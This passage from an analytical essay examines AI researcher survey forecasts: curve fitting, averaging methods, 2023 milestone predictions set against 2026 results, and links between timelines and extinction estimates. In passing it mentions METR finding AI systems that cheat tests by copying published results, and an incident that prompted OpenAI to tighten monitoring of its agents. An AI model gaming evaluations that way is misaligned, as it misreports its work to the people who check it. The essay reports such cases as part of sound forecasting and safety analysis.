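An incident can also lower someone's estimate of the risk. Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times point out that people, governments and companies usually fix problems as they emerge. OpenAI promised to tighten its monitoring of agents and temporarily paused the training of a powerful model, as these optimists would have predicted. A pessimist will reply that the people running the test did not know what was happening until afterwards. Both arguments are reasonable, and we can't tell from the survey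 how its respondents would have interpreted the same events.

### From three numbers to one date

Forecasts about when AI will be able to do particular tasks are easier to check than forecasts about its traits, but each published date depends on how the survey team fits gamma curves to people's answers and averages the curves.

In 2023, among those who supplied years for HLMI, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma distribution has the density

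*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) × *θ*^*k*)

where *t* is the number of years, *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. With *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 years, the chance of arrival comes to 10% by year 5, 50% by year 20 and 88% by year 50. That is close to what a person with those three answers said, though the last point is slightly off.

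Some fitted curves are much further from the respondent's answers. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found one respondent who gave a 90% chance by year 150, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. The team's method picks the curve with the smallest squared differences in probability, so turning 90% into 99.98% counts as no larger an error than turning 50% into 60%. But it multiplies the respondent's odds by hundreds. Adamczewski tried curves that pass exactly through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed, because such errors mostly cancel out across hundreds of people.

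The choice of averaging method matters more. Adamczewski prefers the median to the mean, with what he calls very low confidence. Median curves start later and finish earlier than mean curves, so they look more certain. A third option, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, while the geometric method gives about 1%. The geometric method fails on the survey data because so many fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year that they pull the result to one of those extremes.

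Using the mean instead of the median can give a group credit for one member's correct forecast. Suppose nine researchers give a task a 1% chance of being feasible by 2026 and a tenth gives it 60%. The mean is 6.9% and the median is 1%. If the task is done by then, the mean will be less wrong than the median, but only because of the tenth researcher.

### Five milestones from 2023

Respondents judged when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. If someone has done a task, it was feasible, perhaps some months beforehand. The lack of a success is much weaker evidence that a task is not feasible, since the laboratories may not have tried it.

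| Task | Year of 50% chance, as forecast in 2023 | Evidence by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 (22 years) | Probably done; journals have yet to judge most of the work |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 (27 years) | Claimed; the most famous claim is unverified |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 (12 years) | Unverified |
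| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 (17 years) | Unverified |
| Build a payment processing site from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Plausible from results on long software tasks; unverified |

The forecasts look worst in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-written manuscripts, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites as evidence of progress in the field. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that OpenAI says the others could contain errors. A proof that passes this check is almost certainly valid, but referees have barely started to judge whether such proofs are interesting enough for a top journal.

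The forecast for long-standing problems is harder to judge. The survey gave as an example the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems, one of which is whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In September OpenAI used the same unreleased model to make a claim about those equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so an official decision could not come before late 2028. Acceptance then would still be more than twenty years ahead of the forecast. Less famous problems might count too, and the Los Angeles Times reports that AI systems are already solving some that had been open for decades.

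The combined forecast gave only even odds of publishable theorems by 2045. If the chance of success in each year, given no earlier success, had been constant, the forecasts would have implied about a 9% chance of publishable theorems within three years and about a 7% chance of solving a long-standing problem. Events with a 9% chance are common. The two results are also not separate surprises, since one advance in mathematical reasoning could produce both. The forecast for long-standing problems was odd from the start, though, because it fell three years after the one for HLMI, which includes mathematics.

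A system that can do 11 hours of skilled software work can probably do large parts of the work of replicating a paper. But replication can take a person weeks, and it requires judgement about details the paper leaves out. Any test would also have to guard against the kind of cheating METR found, because a system could appear to succeed by copying the published results without running the experiments.

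Wiring a house needs a robot that can work in an unfinished building, and progress in mathematics and software is very weak evidence about when robots will be able to do that. The 2040 forecast may still prove accurate. If it does, researchers will have misjudged what AI would learn to do first, which is a different mistake from misjudging the speed of AI progress as a whole.

### The moving date for HLMI

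Respondents' forecasts have moved earlier. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. (Portfolio gives 2059 for 2022, the figure first published; Grace and colleagues later recalculated it after small changes to their code.) Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the wait until that date fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, and the passage of time accounts for only eight of those years.

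A forecaster who uses her evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expected to move the date earlier, she would do so now. Three revisions toward earlier dates are only weak evidence that researchers fell short of this standard, since chance alone would produce them one time in eight. But the first revision was one year, and the next two totaled 18 years, after a period that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2022 respondents seem not to have anticipated those systems, or not to have understood their implications.

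The jump in 2023 may instead reflect general excitement about AI, which would affect a vague question about all of human work more than a precise one about Atari games. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had learned something definite about what machines could do, the task dates would probably have moved more too. The mathematics results suggest, however, that the cautious task forecasts were the ones that needed to change more, at least in that field.

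The year by which respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027. Taken together, the 2023 respondents had not ruled out a very fast outcome, and their estimates differed from the earlier ones mostly in how long a slow outcome might take.

Other experts have made the same kind of error on shorter-term forecasts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest task that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Over four fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had already happened. The median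 expert will be right only if the record barely rises for the rest of the year.

In a separate 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute surveyed different people from the ESPAI, and a system can do well on software benchmarks long before it changes how most people work. But the institute's panel seems to have erred in the same direction as ESPAI respondents did on mathematics, despite having extra time and incentives.

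### Builders as forecasters

People who build AI may not be good at predicting it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock followed the predictions of 284 specialists in politics and economics over many years and found that simple rules, such as extending the recent trend, were more accurate. Grace and colleagues cite that work in their caveats. They also count the framing effects and the wide spread of answers as signs of inaccuracy.

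The spread alone proves less than it seems to. If *x*ᵢ are the individual forecasts, *m* is their mean and *T* is the true date, then

(*m* − *T*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *T*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

so the crowd's squared error equals the typical person's squared error minus the spread. Widely scattered answers mean that most individuals are wrong, and also that their mean may be much better than they are. Suppose three researchers predict 2030, 2045 and 2060. If the event comes in 2045, their average is perfect although two of them missed by 15 years. If it comes in 2026, their average is 19 years out, because they all erred in the same direction and averaging can't remove a shared error. The theorem forecast looks like the second case.

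Researchers may also misjudge how much they disagree. Of 671 people asked in 2023 how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot". Yet among those who estimated when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, at least 15% said in seven years or less and at least another 15% said in fifty years or more. "A lot" is vague, but researchers whose estimates are at least 43 years apart do disagree a lot.

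In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania argues that people outside a field can usually trust its consensus, but that AI researchers have no consensus on extinction. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and another quarter were at or above 25%. One of his readers replied that a 2% risk and a 17% risk of extinction call for very similar policies, since both are far too high. That seems right for those two figures, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the risk is 1% or one in a million.

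Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that researchers' answers are inconsistent and unreliable, but she defends using them because policy has to rest on somebody's guesses. Staff at the frontier companies are the obvious candidates for a better-informed group, and some gave their own estimates in September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no time limit, and a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI had said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak, so their estimates are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. Estimates with short deadlines are easier to test, however. If there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown and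 humanity is still here in late 2029, that will count heavily against the 70% estimate, whereas three uneventful years would be almost no evidence against a 5% risk with no deadline.

Forecasts can also draw on trends in computing power and investment, which Sarma and colleagues think have real predictive value. They also say that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's accuracy, and that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. Trends in computing power can help predict timing, but not what a very capable system will do. Researchers' familiarity with the technology ought to help most with predicting such a system's behavior, and their early record on unexpected methods is at least respectable.

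### Does being wrong about speed mean being wrong about danger?

If AI is advancing faster than researchers expected, their extinction estimates may be too low, because there is less time to make the systems safe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts reason this way. Their median probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert who accepted those figures and shifted 25 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise her overall estimate by two percentage points.

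ESPAI respondents' estimates of extinction risk have not closely followed their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. Their median on the general extinction question stayed the same in 2023, when the HLMI date changed sharply, and doubled in 2024, when the date changed much less. Their views on what would follow HLMI barely changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty.

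Errors about speed could also mean that the danger is smaller than researchers thought. In 2023 they expected machines to prove publishable theorems at about the time they could do everything else. If machines can prove such theorems in 2026 but still can't wire a house, then great ability in one field does not bring general power, and people who took advanced mathematics as a sign that the dangerous period had begun have reason to worry a little less. Machines that write checkable proofs might even help directly, since the survey counted the mathematical checking of AI software as safety research. A pessimist would answer that AI could do harm without physical skills such as wiring, for example by breaking into computer networks.

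Low estimates may also already allow for people's reactions. Another of Hanania's readers suggested that some optimists expect governments to restrict the technology before it kills anyone. A forecast that assumes restrictions can't support an argument against them. And if a pessimist's warning leads people to prevent the harm, the warning will look wrong afterwards.

Comparing individual answers in the 2023 data would be a better test than any of these arguments. About 250 people gave dates for publishable theorems, and nearly all of them also answered one of the extinction questions. Some must have given dates far earlier than 2045. If those people also gave higher extinction estimates than the rest, the researchers who were closest to right about mathematics were more worried about extinction. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner and gave higher extinction estimates,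 which is weak evidence of this pattern because regions differ in many other ways. Even a clear result would justify only a modest shift towards the early forecasters' view of the danger, since they might have been right about theorems by luck.
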